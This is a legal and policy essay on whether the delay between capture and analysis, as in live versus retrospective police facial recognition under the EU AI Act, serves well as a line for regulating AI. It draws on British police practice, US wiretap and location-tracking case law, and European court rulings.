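# Real-Time and Retrospective Use as a Line for Regulating AI

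## What the line separates

Some laws treat an AI system more strictly when it analyses events as they happen than when it analyses recordings of them. The clearest case is the European Union's 2024 AI Act. According to *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary in the European criminal law journal eucrim, the Act prohibits police from identifying people live in public places by their faces or other bodily features, with limited exceptions. It allows police to identify people this way in recorded footage under lighter conditions.

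The line separates two uses of remote biometric identification, which means finding out who someone is by comparing their face, gait or voice with a database, usually at a distance and without their taking part. In real-time use, capture, comparison and identification happen without significant delay. When this is done with faces, police call it live facial recognition. Retrospective use identifies people in material recorded earlier, and the AI Act calls it "post" remote biometric identification.

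Most of the examples here are British because police in Britain use facial recognition heavily and publish their procedures, although the country is outside the Act and has no statute specific to the technology. In 2024, live systems in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces, and police used retrospective facial recognition 252,798 times, according to POST, the office that briefs the UK Parliament on science and technology. The live figure is a count of people who happened to walk past a camera, so it isn't directly comparable with the retrospective figure, which is a count of searches that somebody chose to run.

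### One search, step by step

British Transport Police, the force that covers the railways, began a trial of live facial recognition at London stations on 11 February 2026. In August the force added Underground stations and extended the trial until November, as Police Professional reported in *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) describes how a search works.

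Facial recognition software typically needs a camera image with 20 to 100 pixels between the centres of a person's eyes, and a typical two-megapixel camera can handle three or four people walking side by side. From each usable face, the software extracts a template, a set of numbers that represents the face's features. All later steps use these templates instead of the pictures. Each algorithm makes its own kind of template, so a police force that changes its algorithm has to generate new templates from the original photographs.

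The system then compares the new template with those in a database. For a live search, the database is a watchlist of people the system looks for. At British Transport Police, it typically holds between several hundred and a few thousand entries. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the system discards scores below a set threshold. Thresholds run from 0 to 1, and some live police systems use 0.6, according to POST. A lower threshold catches more of the people police want, but it also produces more false matches, in which the system mistakes one person for another.

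No threshold removes the uncertainty in facial recognition. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes the technique as probabilistic in its *Guidelines 05/2022 on the use of facial recognition technology* (2022). The software estimates how likely it is that two templates belong to the same person, and treats them as a match if the estimate is above a threshold that the user or the developer sets.

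A score above the threshold triggers an alert. An operator then compares the two pictures, and an officer on the ground makes the final decision on whether to approach the person. Under the railway force's policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, and officers should normally make further checks first.

All of this is identification, which compares one face with many to find out who somebody is. Verification compares one face with one stored image to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. Phones do this when they unlock, and so do the passport gates at British airports, as the UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) explains. The AI Act leaves verification out of its rules on remote identification. According to a passage in its preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 17* page, this is because verification probably has a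 minor impact on people's rights, whereas remote identification may process the biometric data of large numbers of people who take no active part. That reason is unrelated to speed, and unlocking a phone is as immediate as any search of a crowd, so even the AI Act does not sort uses by timing alone.

### Three intervals

"Real-time" sounds like a single property, but people use it of at least three different lengths of time.

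The AI Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires that capture, comparison and identification all occur "without a significant delay". The *capture-to-match delay* is the time between recording a person and comparing the recording with a database. The definition does not cover what police do with the match or how soon they do it.

The railway force's policy uses "real-time" for that later stage. Under the policy, matching should be fast enough to allow a "real-time response", meaning one that reaches the person before they have moved too far away. For the response, the relevant interval is the *match-to-action delay*, the time between a system's output and the action taken on it, during which a person can check that output. According to the policy, acting on an alert always takes longer than producing one, because the operator has to assess it and pass it to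 an officer.

The Act's preamble also distinguishes the systems by the age of their material. It associates real-time systems with "live" or "near-live" material, and "post" systems with footage that existed before anyone used the system on it. The *look-back period* is how far back the stored material goes, whereas the capture-to-match delay is measured for each search. If a force keeps video for 31 days and searches yesterday's, the delay is one day, but the look-back period is 31 days.

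For facial recognition, the look-back period here covers the footage, not the reference photograph, which can be much older. In one case from the government's guide, police matched CCTV of a man who had attacked a woman to a custody photo taken 14 years earlier.

### One man, three searches

Suppose a man wanted by the courts for robbery walks into a London station at six on a Monday evening and steals a passenger's phone. Police could identify him in any of three ways.

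Suppose the force is running a live deployment that evening. A camera on a mast films him and everyone else who crosses the zone it covers. The software finds him on the watchlist almost at once, the operator compares the pictures, and an officer near the ticket barriers stops him. The check has to be quick because he is walking. The software immediately deletes the biometric data of everyone who does not match, and it normally keeps the data behind an alert for no more than 24 hours after the deployment. The live search cannot show where he was last week. But the force keeps the ordinary video from the same cameras for up to 31 days, and nothing in the technology prevents a later search of it.

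Suppose instead that there is no live camera, but an officer sees the theft and stops the thief, who gives a false name. The officer photographs him, and a phone app compares the picture with custody images on the spot. This is operator-initiated use, which POST calls "near real-time". The app searches one face, and the officer can question the man before deciding what to do. The government's factsheet, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), which has the same title as the guide, describes a man whom officers found in an insecure property and suspected of giving false details. The app matched him to a European Arrest Warrant that had been outstanding for 13 years.

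If nobody stops the thief, the search becomes retrospective. The passenger reports the theft, and ten days later a detective obtains the station's video, picks out a clear frame and sends it to a trained operator. The operator runs it against the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The search returns a list of the most similar images, and the operator decides whether any of them shows the man. An investigating officer reviews that decision with the other evidence and arrests him two days later.

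| Search | Capture-to-match delay | Match-to-action delay | Look-back period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | A second or two | Under a minute | None |
| Operator-initiated | Under a minute | A few minutes, with the man present | None |
| Retrospective | Ten days | Two days | Up to 31 days |

The times are illustrative, except for the 31 days, which is the railway force's limit for its own cameras, applied here to the station's. Real retrospective searches can be far quicker. The factsheet describes an assault by men who had forced their way into a woman's home, in which police made an identification by retrospective search within 10 minutes and an arrest within 24 hours. Investigators usually work with a long match-to-action delay, but the software does not require one, and an officer in a hurry could act on a retrospective match within minutes. In the live search, the man's walking pace limits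 the time for checking. A short capture-to-match delay therefore tends to mean a short match-to-action delay, but a long capture-to-match delay does not guarantee that anyone checks the result carefully.

### Why lawmakers like a timing rule, and how it fails

A law could instead do without the line and have someone weigh each use on its merits. The railway force already does this for its live deployments. Before each one, a senior officer must judge whether it is likely to achieve a policing objective, whether less intrusive means would do, and whether it fairly balances police aims against people's rights.

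The British government is considering a similar law. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office lists factors that decide how far a search interferes with privacy, among them the seriousness of the harm, whether the search is overt, how many people it affects and whether the data came from another source, such as a passport application. The list does not include delay. The consultation's questions do not distinguish between live, retrospective and operator-initiated use, because the Home Office wants a framework that fits every existing and possible use.

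Lawyers call a test of this kind a standard, as opposed to a rule, which depends on a fact fixed in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between them, distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule's content is set before people act, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content afterwards, when judging what they did.

Most of the appeal of a timing rule is that it is easy to apply. A police force can read it before buying equipment and know what it may do. An inspector can check compliance by comparing two time stamps, one from the recording and one from the search, without judging whether the search was proportionate. Writing a good rule takes more work at the start because lawmakers have to foresee the cases, but they do that work once and police run these searches by the thousand.

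A rule based on timing is imprecise because it uses delay as a proxy for what lawmakers worry about, such as mass scanning of crowds or officers stopping the wrong person. Delay is easier to observe than these harms, but the rule gives the wrong result when the two don't match. For example, a pure timing rule would forbid a live search for one missing child, even if the system immediately deleted every other face. It would also allow police to take a month of video from outside a mosque and identify everyone who went in.

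A police force could also get around a ban on instant matching by holding the video for ten minutes before matching it. To prevent this, the AI Act's definition of real-time use includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". This closes the obvious loophole, but the Act does not say how long a significant delay is. Freshfields, a law firm, says this must be assessed case by case, and that a delay is generally significant once the person has probably left the place. The times of recording and matching therefore no longer settle every case, and the rule loses some of the predictability that was a reason to adopt it.

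Four questions, then, test whether a timing boundary is sound:

1. Can a police force, and later a court, tell cheaply and in advance which side of the line a use falls on?
2. How many harmless uses does the line forbid or burden?
3. How many harmful uses does it let through?
4. Can a deployer (the AI Act's word for the body that uses an AI system, such as a police force) move a use across the line by changing the design while the harm stays the same?

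Any workable rule will do badly on at least one of these in some cases. That isn't reason enough to reject a rule, because officers and judges who weigh each case also make mistakes, and their mistakes are harder to predict.

The same tests apply outside policing, for example to AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, such as running code or sending payments, without being told each step. Suppose one company's agent pays invoices as they arrive. Another company uses AI for decision support, where a person is meant to make the decision: the system recommends a payment in the morning and a clerk approves it after lunch. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers both, since it includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy" whose outputs may be recommendations or decisions. Both may read an invoice equally fast, but they differ in the time between output and action,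 which for the agent is close to zero unless someone builds in a pause for approval. On this measure, live facial recognition is closer to the decision-support system, despite its speed, because the railway force's policy forbids any action based on an alert alone. A rule that measured only the delay between capture and match would cover the station camera but not the agent.

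## How surveillance law came to treat live interception and stored records differently

Since 1986, US federal law has set stricter conditions for intercepting communications in transit than for obtaining copies that a company already holds. Police therefore have a reason to describe the communications they want as stored copies, and American prosecutors have made this argument about private messages. A police force that held video for ten minutes to escape a ban on instant matching would be making the same argument.

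### Two statutes and two kinds of order

The stricter conditions go back to two Supreme Court decisions of 1967. In *Berger v. New York*, the Court struck down a state law that let police eavesdrop for two months on a single showing of probable cause, meaning good grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Officers did not have to specify an offence or describe the conversations they wanted, and they could record anyone who spoke near the device. In *Katz v. United States*, the Court held that the government needed a warrant to record a man's calls from a public phone booth, even though the recordings totalled only 18 minutes.

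Congress responded in 1968 with the Wiretap Act. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Facebook, Inc. v. State of New Jersey* (2023) sets out the requirements for a wiretap order under the Act. The investigation must concern one of a set of serious offences. Prosecutors must show that ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. Officers must stop listening once a call proves irrelevant, a duty called minimisation. A federal order lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it, and the judge can demand progress reports. The people overheard receive notice afterwards.

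In 1986, Congress extended the Wiretap Act to electronic communications such as email. In the same package it passed the Stored Communications Act, which covers messages held by a service provider. Police can obtain these messages with an ordinary search warrant. The statute also allows a subpoena or a lesser court order for messages more than 180 days old, but a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the government needs a warrant for the contents of emails regardless of the statute. The Stored Communications Act imposes no minimisation duty and does not require police to try other methods first.

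There is a reasonable case for treating live interception and stored records differently. A judge who approves a search of stored messages can limit it to one account and a range of dates, and the messages already exist. A wiretap collects conversations that have not happened when the judge approves it, including calls from people about unrelated matters. This argument depends on the difference between past and future communications, but the courts at first used a different distinction.

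### Was the message still on its way?

The Wiretap Act applies when somebody "intercepts" a communication, which it defines as acquiring the contents with a device. The definition has no timing requirement, but federal appeals courts added one, called contemporaneity, which means that a person must acquire a message during its transmission to intercept it. The idea comes from *United States v. Turk* (1976), in which an officer played two cassette tapes from a seized car.

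*Steve Jackson Games v. U.S. Secret Service* (1994) applied to email the requirement that an interception occur during transmission. Agents had taken a computer that ran an electronic bulletin board and read 162 private messages that the recipients had not yet opened. The Fifth Circuit held that this was not an interception because the messages were no longer in transit. It relied partly on the wording Congress adopted in 1986, which included stored communications in the definition covering phone calls (which brought in voicemail) but not in the one covering email.

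In *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002), the Ninth Circuit took the same view of an employer that had accessed an employee's password-protected website and read the posts there. The court used a dictionary definition to reason that intercepting something means stopping it "before arrival".

In 2001, Congress moved stored voicemail across this line, from the Wiretap Act to the weaker rules for stored messages, although the recordings themselves had not changed and were as private as before.

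Email also makes "in transit" hard to apply, because each server on a message's route stores it briefly before passing it on. If any storage at all puts a message outside the Wiretap Act, an eavesdropper who copies it during one of these pauses has not intercepted it under the Act.

The defendant in *United States v. Councilman* made this argument. His company provided email accounts, and it had copied a third party's messages to its customers before the customers could read them. In 2005, the full First Circuit ruled against him. It held that the Act protects a message during the brief storage that is part of its delivery, and it declined to decide whether interception has to be contemporaneous.

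Other courts kept the contemporaneity requirement but applied it more loosely. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), an employee had set his supervisor's account to forward every incoming email to him. The server sent each copy within a second, which the Seventh Circuit called "contemporaneous by any standard". In *Luis v. Zang* (2016), the Sixth Circuit extended the Act to near real-time monitoring. Neither court set a maximum delay.

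### A request every fifteen minutes

In March 2021, police in New Jersey tested how much delay would make collecting a user's communications count as obtaining stored records rather than live interception. The state police were investigating one Facebook user for drug offences, and a county sheriff's office was investigating another in a separate gang and drug case. In each case a judge issued a communications data warrant, the state's equivalent of a search warrant.

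The warrants covered messages going back to December 2020 for Maurice and January 2021 for Anthony, and Facebook handed those over. They also ordered Facebook to supply all new content from the accounts over the next 30 days, including private messages. The warrants called this "real time" access, though Facebook could deliver the messages only about every 15 minutes because it had to store them briefly before forwarding them.

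The State argued that it was asking for stored data, since each message would be stored on Facebook's servers by the time police received it. Facebook argued that the law distinguished between messages that already existed and messages that did not yet exist. Two trial judges agreed with Facebook. An appeals court then sided with the State, although it limited each warrant to ten days. In June 2023, the Supreme Court of New Jersey unanimously reversed and held that police needed a wiretap order.

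The court began with the wording of the statutes on stored data. The federal statute covers a communication that "is" or "has been" in storage, and the court would not add "will be". In federal statutes, the present tense generally includes the future unless the context suggests otherwise, and the court thought it did here. The laws on wiretaps and on devices that log dialled numbers both cover future collection, and both set time limits and renewal procedures. The law on stored messages has neither, presumably because its drafters were not thinking about continuing surveillance.

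The contemporaneity cases did not support the State's argument either. The court reviewed their facts and found that the decisions applying the strict rule all concerned stored material, such as tapes, website posts and saved emails. None involved anyone monitoring an account while its owner was using it.

The court's argument about evasion is the one that applies most usefully to other timing rules. Facebook could not deliver data in less than 15 minutes under either kind of order, so on the State's reading, police would never again need a wiretap order for a Facebook account. If better technology later removed the delay, police could ask the company to wait a few minutes before sending each batch. "That cannot be right", the court wrote. The AI Act closes the same loophole.

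The court also relied on the state constitution. Both sides accepted that wiretap law would apply if Facebook could deliver the messages instantly, and the court saw the same privacy interest in the same messages delivered a few minutes later. It called the arrangement the "functional equivalent of wiretap surveillance". The State had compared the repeated deliveries to officers returning to a house to finish an interrupted search. The court rejected that comparison because each delivery would contain messages that people had just written.

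The test becomes whether the messages existed when the judge signed the order, rather than how long police waited to get them. This is easy to check, and nobody can change the answer by storing the data for a while. But it strangely gave three months of Maurice's past messages less protection than the next 30 days of messages, since police needed only an ordinary warrant for the past messages and a wiretap order for the future ones.

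New Jersey's Public Defender argued that the contents of a whole account reveal so much that past messages should also get wiretap-style protection. Nobody had appealed over the historical messages, and the court did not address them except to say that police must take steps to avoid privileged material. It also did not decide how soon police may seek another ordinary warrant for messages that have accumulated since the last one. Police could perhaps get much of what a wiretap provides through repeated warrants, though they would have to satisfy a judge each time.

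The ruling binds only New Jersey, but it seems to match practice elsewhere. Microsoft and Google told the court that police made more than 25,000 requests for content in 2021. Only 16 sought continuing surveillance, and all were wiretap orders.

### Location data and the argument from searching the past

For location data, American courts have sometimes treated the stored record as the greater threat. At first they saw little problem with live tracking. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police used a radio beeper to help them follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, because anyone could have watched the car on public roads. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), which involved a GPS tracker, five justices thought that prolonged tracking intruded on privacy.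 Following someone for a long time had always been difficult and expensive, so people could reasonably expect that police would rarely do it.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) concerned records that existed before police took any interest in them. Whenever a phone connects to a mast, the phone company logs the time and the mast, which gives a rough location. Police investigating a string of robberies obtained these logs for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. The logs recorded his location an average of 101 times a day, each time to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining seven days of such records is a search, for which police generally need a warrant.

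The Court reasoned partly from how much phone location records reveal, since a phone goes with its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and partly from the ability they give police to search the past. To track a car with a GPS device, police must first choose the car, and they learn only where it goes from then on. Phone companies log everyone's location and at the time kept the logs for up to five years, so whoever police came to suspect had, in the Court's words, "effectively been tailed every moment of every day". Police could look up where that person had been long before anyone suspected them.

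On this view the look-back period matters most, because each additional month of stored records extends what a search can reach. The reversal is only partial, though. *Carpenter* calls for an ordinary warrant, which is still much easier to get than a wiretap order. The Court also expressly declined to rule on live phone tracking or on "tower dumps", in which police ask for information on every phone that connected to a particular mast during some period.

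Courts then disagreed about live tracking. Police usually track a phone live by having the phone company "ping" it, which makes the phone reveal its position. In *Sims v. State* (2019), the highest criminal court in Texas held that a few pings over less than three hours were not a search. In *United States v. Hammond* (2021), the Seventh Circuit held the same for several hours of tracking on public roads. It thought this tracking was closer to the beeper in *Knotts* than to the archive in *Carpenter*.

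The highest court in Massachusetts reached the opposite conclusion in *Commonwealth v. Almonor* (2019), under the state's constitution. It held that police conduct a search when they cause a phone to reveal its present location, even with one ping. Phone companies keep logs for business reasons, but the company in this case pinged the phone only because police asked it to. Live tracking is therefore open to an objection that doesn't depend on how much of a person's location history police can see.

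### Where *Chatrie* leaves the question

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify whose phones were inside a boundary drawn on a map at a given time. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

In May 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police had no suspect. Twenty-five days later they obtained a warrant for Location History, a Google service that logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The search then went through three stages:

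1. Google supplied data without names for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. There were 19 users.
2. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, both inside and outside the boundary.
3. Police chose three of the nine, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie.

The government argued that obtaining a record of two hours of someone's movements reveals too little about them to count as a search. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed on 29 June 2026, reasoning that even a single trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally can be private and that the Fourth Amendment has no exception for small intrusions. The Court also thought that the two-hour limit did little to protect anyone, because police were choosing from a database of everyone's movements and knew in hindsight exactly which hours would help them.

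Justice Gorsuch agreed that this was a search, but because the records were Chatrie's own property. The majority's reasoning did not convince him. He asked why tracking a person digitally for an hour or two should invade their privacy when an officer could tail them for as long without a warrant. The majority would answer that police cannot go back in time to tail someone. No officer was tailing Chatrie before the robbery, and none could have been tailing all 19 people near the credit union. That answer explains the result for geofences, but it is weaker when police follow one known suspect's phone live, which is much more like sending an officer to tail the suspect.

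In dissent, Justice Alito thought Chatrie had voluntarily given Google his location, as customers give information to banks, whose records police can obtain without a warrant. He also called the dispute obsolete. In July 2025, Google moved Location History from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. At least for this service, the change probably protects users' privacy more than the judgment does, because police no longer have a central archive to search.

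The Court left the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid and, if it was not, whether prosecutors may still use the evidence because officers relied on the warrant in good faith. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have held the second and third stages unlawful because the warrant let officers choose whom to examine more closely without going back to a judge.

Short periods of stored location data now have constitutional protection, which Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* treats as one of the decision's major effects. Protection against live tracking is less certain, because the holding is about historical records and the concern about choosing hours with hindsight does not apply to a live ping. But *Sims* and *Hammond* relied on short durations, and *Hammond* also relied on *Knotts*. The Court has now refused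 to exempt short searches and has limited *Knotts* to rudimentary technology.

Justice Alito read the majority as requiring a warrant for any phone location data from a third party, however brief the period. That reading would also cover live pings, and lower courts will find it hard to avoid. Tower dumps, the other question left open in 2018, may also require a warrant. NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, sees a strong argument that they are now searches, even though each covers a small area and a short time.

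### Two European courts

The European Union's highest court has explicitly ranked live access to data as more intrusive than access to stored records. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided in October 2020, a French digital rights group challenged surveillance laws that covered traffic and location data. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when and for how long, but not the contents of the communication.

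The Court of Justice held that real-time access to location data is more intrusive than later access because it allows almost total monitoring of a phone's user. A government may collect traffic and location data in real time only about people whom it has a valid reason to suspect of involvement in terrorism. It must first get permission from a court or an independent body, except in urgent cases, when that review must follow within a short time. For anyone else, the government may access the data only later, and only if objective evidence suggests that the data could help to combat terrorism.

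The same judgment limits data retention just as strictly. A government may not order phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight crime, even serious crime. It may do so for a limited time if it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order. For serious crime, retention must target particular groups of people or places. A government may require companies to keep some less revealing data more widely, such as the IP addresses from which people connect.

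The Court of Justice limits how much data a government can make phone companies store, which addresses the worry in *Carpenter* at an earlier point than American law does. American phone companies keep records for their own purposes, and the Constitution applies when police ask to see them. Because the Court of Justice limits storage, it can treat live access as worse than access to stored records without leaving those records unprotected. A rule that copied only this ranking would lack the limit on storage.

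The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, considered both uses of facial recognition against the same man. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, a messaging service. Glukhin said they used facial recognition to identify him from these pictures, then used live facial recognition to find and arrest him in the metro several days later. A Russian court fined him for holding a solo demonstration without notice.

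In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that police violated Glukhin's right to private life both by using facial recognition to identify him from stored images and by using it live to locate him. He had protested peacefully and endangered nobody, and the offence was minor. Russian law did not require police to record when they used the technology, so he had no direct proof that they had. The Court accepted his account, partly because nothing else explained how police had identified him so quickly.

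The Court also said that facial recognition needs a high level of justification and that live use needs the highest. It gave little reason for this ranking and barely addressed the separate question of which use intrudes more. The ranking did not affect the outcome, because the Court found the retrospective search unjustified as well. *Glukhin* is therefore better authority for limiting both uses to serious cases than for treating them differently.

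### AI that listens to calls

In California, whether a message is still on its way now matters to companies that sell AI for phone calls and meetings. Section 631 of the 1967 California Invasion of Privacy Act forbids wiretapping. One clause covers anyone who, without the consent of everyone involved, reads a message or tries to learn its contents while it is "in transit". People can sue for $5,000 per violation, so damages could be large for a product that handles millions of calls.

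In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), people who had phoned companies including Verizon and Hulu sued Google over its call-centre software. The software can talk to callers itself, or it can listen to their calls with human agents, transcribe the conversation and suggest replies. Google argued that it was only supplying a tool to the company being called, and that a company cannot eavesdrop on its own calls.

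In February 2025, a federal judge in San Francisco let the case go ahead. The plaintiffs had alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its own AI models, and the judge held that this capability was enough to make Google an outsider to the conversation, whether or not Google ever used the calls that way. In August 2025, another judge on the same court took a similar approach in *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a suit over an AI assistant that answers restaurants' phones and takes orders.

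These plaintiffs have little trouble proving timing, because an assistant that suggests replies during a call has to process the words as people speak them. The claim is harder to prove when the software can wait until messages arrive. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (2025), a shopper sued Converse over its website's chat service, which ran on Salesforce software. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit.

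*Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025) had the same outcome, though the information was much more sensitive. A clinic's website had sent Meta information about a woman's visits, and the judge found that Meta had not read it until after it arrived. He also called the statute's language "a total mess" and urged California's legislature to fix it.

The reasoning in those cases also applies to AI assistants, though neither case involved one. Suppose two companies sell software that summarises meetings. One transcribes the discussion live, and the other processes a recording that night. Both get the same words and could train a model on them, but only the first clearly reads anything in transit. A developer could therefore reduce its legal exposure under this clause by making its product slower, much as the New Jersey police hoped to benefit from a 15-minute delay.

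A suit filed against Otter.ai in August 2025 alleges that its meeting assistant joins video calls and records people without their consent, and that the company uses the recordings to train its models. Analysing the recordings later would not necessarily protect such a company, because section 632 of the same Act separately forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and a recording can break that rule whenever the analysis happens.

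## How the EU AI Act draws the line

The EU AI Act makes timing part of its definition but doesn't specify a length of time. In the United States, by contrast, judges read a timing requirement into a wiretap statute that contained none.

### The definitions and the Commission's test

Article 3(42) defines real-time use as use without "a significant delay", and counts limited short delays as real-time. Article 3(43) defines a "post" system as any remote biometric identification system that is not real-time. No category lies between the two, so which rules apply depends on what "significant" means.

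Recital 17, in the Act's preamble, adds little precision. It describes real-time processing as instantaneous, near-instantaneous or in any event without significant delay. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles of an EU law, but recitals cannot create duties on their own.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published in February and in final form in July, treat a delay as generally significant "at least when" the person has probably left the place where the system captured the biometric data. The guidelines rely on time because police increasingly use the same devices for live and recorded searches, so the equipment used doesn't distinguish them. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

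A delay is significant if the person has probably left. The words "at least" leave open whether a delay is significant when the person is probably still there, although the natural inference is that it is not.

The guidelines illustrate the test with a concert. If the system screens visitors as they arrive, the use is real-time. If cameras only film the arrivals, and police run the identification software on the video after the concert in response to an incident during it, the use is retrospective.

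### Four delays at one station

Suppose the station in the earlier example is in an EU country. The man steals a phone at six in the evening, a camera films him walking away, and police software matches his face to a database after 5 seconds, 4 minutes, 40 minutes or a day.

After 5 seconds he is still within sight of the camera, and the use is plainly real-time.

The 4-minute match is harder to classify. He is probably still on the platform if the station is a terminus with a train every half hour, but he has probably left if it is an underground station with a train every two minutes, which makes the delay significant under the guidelines. But police could then avoid the ban at any busy underground station by holding video for four minutes, and the definition includes short delays to prevent this. The guidelines also describe real-time systems as tools for reacting quickly and tracking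 people's movements, and four minutes is quick enough for both. A court would probably call this search real-time, but it would have to rely on the rule against circumvention and set aside whether he had left.

After 40 minutes nearly every passenger has left the station, so the search looks retrospective. That is less clear if the suspect works in the station's coffee shop or sleeps in the ticket hall. The guidelines refer to "the person", but software that searches a crowd processes everyone's face, and some people stay much longer than others. If only the suspect's departure counts, police may not know which rules apply until they know who the suspect is.

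A biometric match made a day after the footage was recorded is retrospective at a station, but it might not be at a four-day music festival where the audience camps on the site, because the person may still be there.

The word "place" is also vague. If it meant the area a camera covers, a delay of half a minute would be significant, since people walk through that area in seconds. It must mean something larger, but it could be the platform, the station or the whole rail network. Police who learn after 40 minutes that a suspect boarded a particular train can still meet him at the other end. He has left the place where the camera filmed him by then, but the match is nearly as useful for catching him as a live one.

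The guidelines' concert examples leave out a similar case, in which a fight breaks out halfway through and police search the entrance video while the audience is still inside. An hour may have passed since the recording, but officers could still walk in and arrest whoever the software identifies. The search is probably better classified as real-time, although the same delay at the station would make it retrospective.

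The limit on the delay between capture and match therefore depends, in effect, on whether police could still act on the match at the scene. This fits the worry about hasty stops better than a fixed number of minutes would, but it makes the rule less simple. An inspector with two time stamps can settle the 5-second case and nearly always the one-day case, but also needs to know the timetable for the cases in between. Lawmakers could have set a limit of, say, 24 hours, which would have been easy to apply. But the live rules would then also have restricted police who had a clear picture of a violent attacker an hour after a street attack.

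### The five elements of the ban

Timing is only one condition of the ban in Article 5(1)(h). The European Commission lists five, and all of them must be present:

1. The system performs remote biometric identification, in which people take no active part. A sign about cameras does not make passers-by active participants. They would have to step consciously in front of a camera set up for that purpose. Software that follows a suspect to see which way he runs can also count.
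2. Somebody uses the system. The ban does not cover selling it, or installing cameras that are capable of live identification.
3. The use is in real time.
4. The use takes place in a publicly accessible space, meaning a physical place open to an undetermined number of people. Private ownership and entrance fees make no difference, so stations, shops and stadiums all count. Prisons, border checkpoints, workplaces restricted to staff and online spaces do not.
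5. The purpose is law enforcement, by the police or by someone acting on their behalf.

Oddly, the last condition means that a shopping centre can use live facial recognition on its own behalf to find shoplifters without falling under the ban, but the ban applies if the police entrust it with the same task. Customers may notice no difference. Data protection law still limits the centre's own use. The Dutch data protection authority, for example, has warned a supermarket over live facial recognition.

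A remote identification system is normally "high-risk" if any of the five elements is missing, and retrospective police use falls into this category. The Act allows people to sell and use high-risk systems under conditions such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight.

None of the Act's other bans depends on how quickly a system works. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* page, a law firm's copy of the original article, prohibits:

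- harmful manipulation or deception
- harmful exploitation of people's age, disability or social or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
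- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

An employer that analyses workers' emotions from recordings of last week's video calls breaks the same rule as one that does it during the calls. Lawmakers objected to the inference itself, which is equally intrusive whether it is made during the call or afterwards. They were willing, however, to let police use facial recognition to identify people, and objected mainly to certain ways of doing it.

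The ban on scraping may also restrict retrospective use. If police extracted a template from every passing face immediately but compared the templates with a watchlist a day later, they would not be using a real-time system under Article 3(42). But they might be building a prohibited database if they got the templates by untargeted scraping of CCTV footage. Whether a force "scrapes" footage from its own cameras is debatable.

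### When police may search live

The Act allows live identification for three purposes, and only where it is strictly necessary:

- finding specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable
- locating or identifying someone suspected or convicted of one of 16 types of serious crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country

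Unlike a pure timing rule, the Act can therefore permit a live search for one missing child.

Under Article 5(5), these exceptions apply only in countries that pass a law allowing some or all of them. A country may also set stricter rules than the Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, practice may differ between countries because national criminal law defines the offences and sets the sentences, so police in one country may be allowed to search live for a suspect when police across the border are not.

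In the station example, the man was already wanted for robbery. The Act's list of crimes covers robbery only if it is organised or armed, so if he robbed alone and without a weapon, no police force in the EU may search for him live. Stealing a phone is not on the list either. In an example from the guidelines, police have a composite picture of a burglar and limit the search to certain streets and one weekend. The search is still illegal because burglary is not on the list.

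Article 5(2) allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual", even when the crime is on the Act's list. Under the European Commission's guidelines, police at a city festival may not compare everyone at the entrances with a watchlist of wanted people in the hope of finding some of them. They may be able to search for one suspect with a European Arrest Warrant for drug trafficking if they have his photograph and reason to expect him there. The Commission also rejects the use of live identification from a police van outside a football match with a watchlist that mixes suspects, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people, because the list is too unspecific and has no link to the match.

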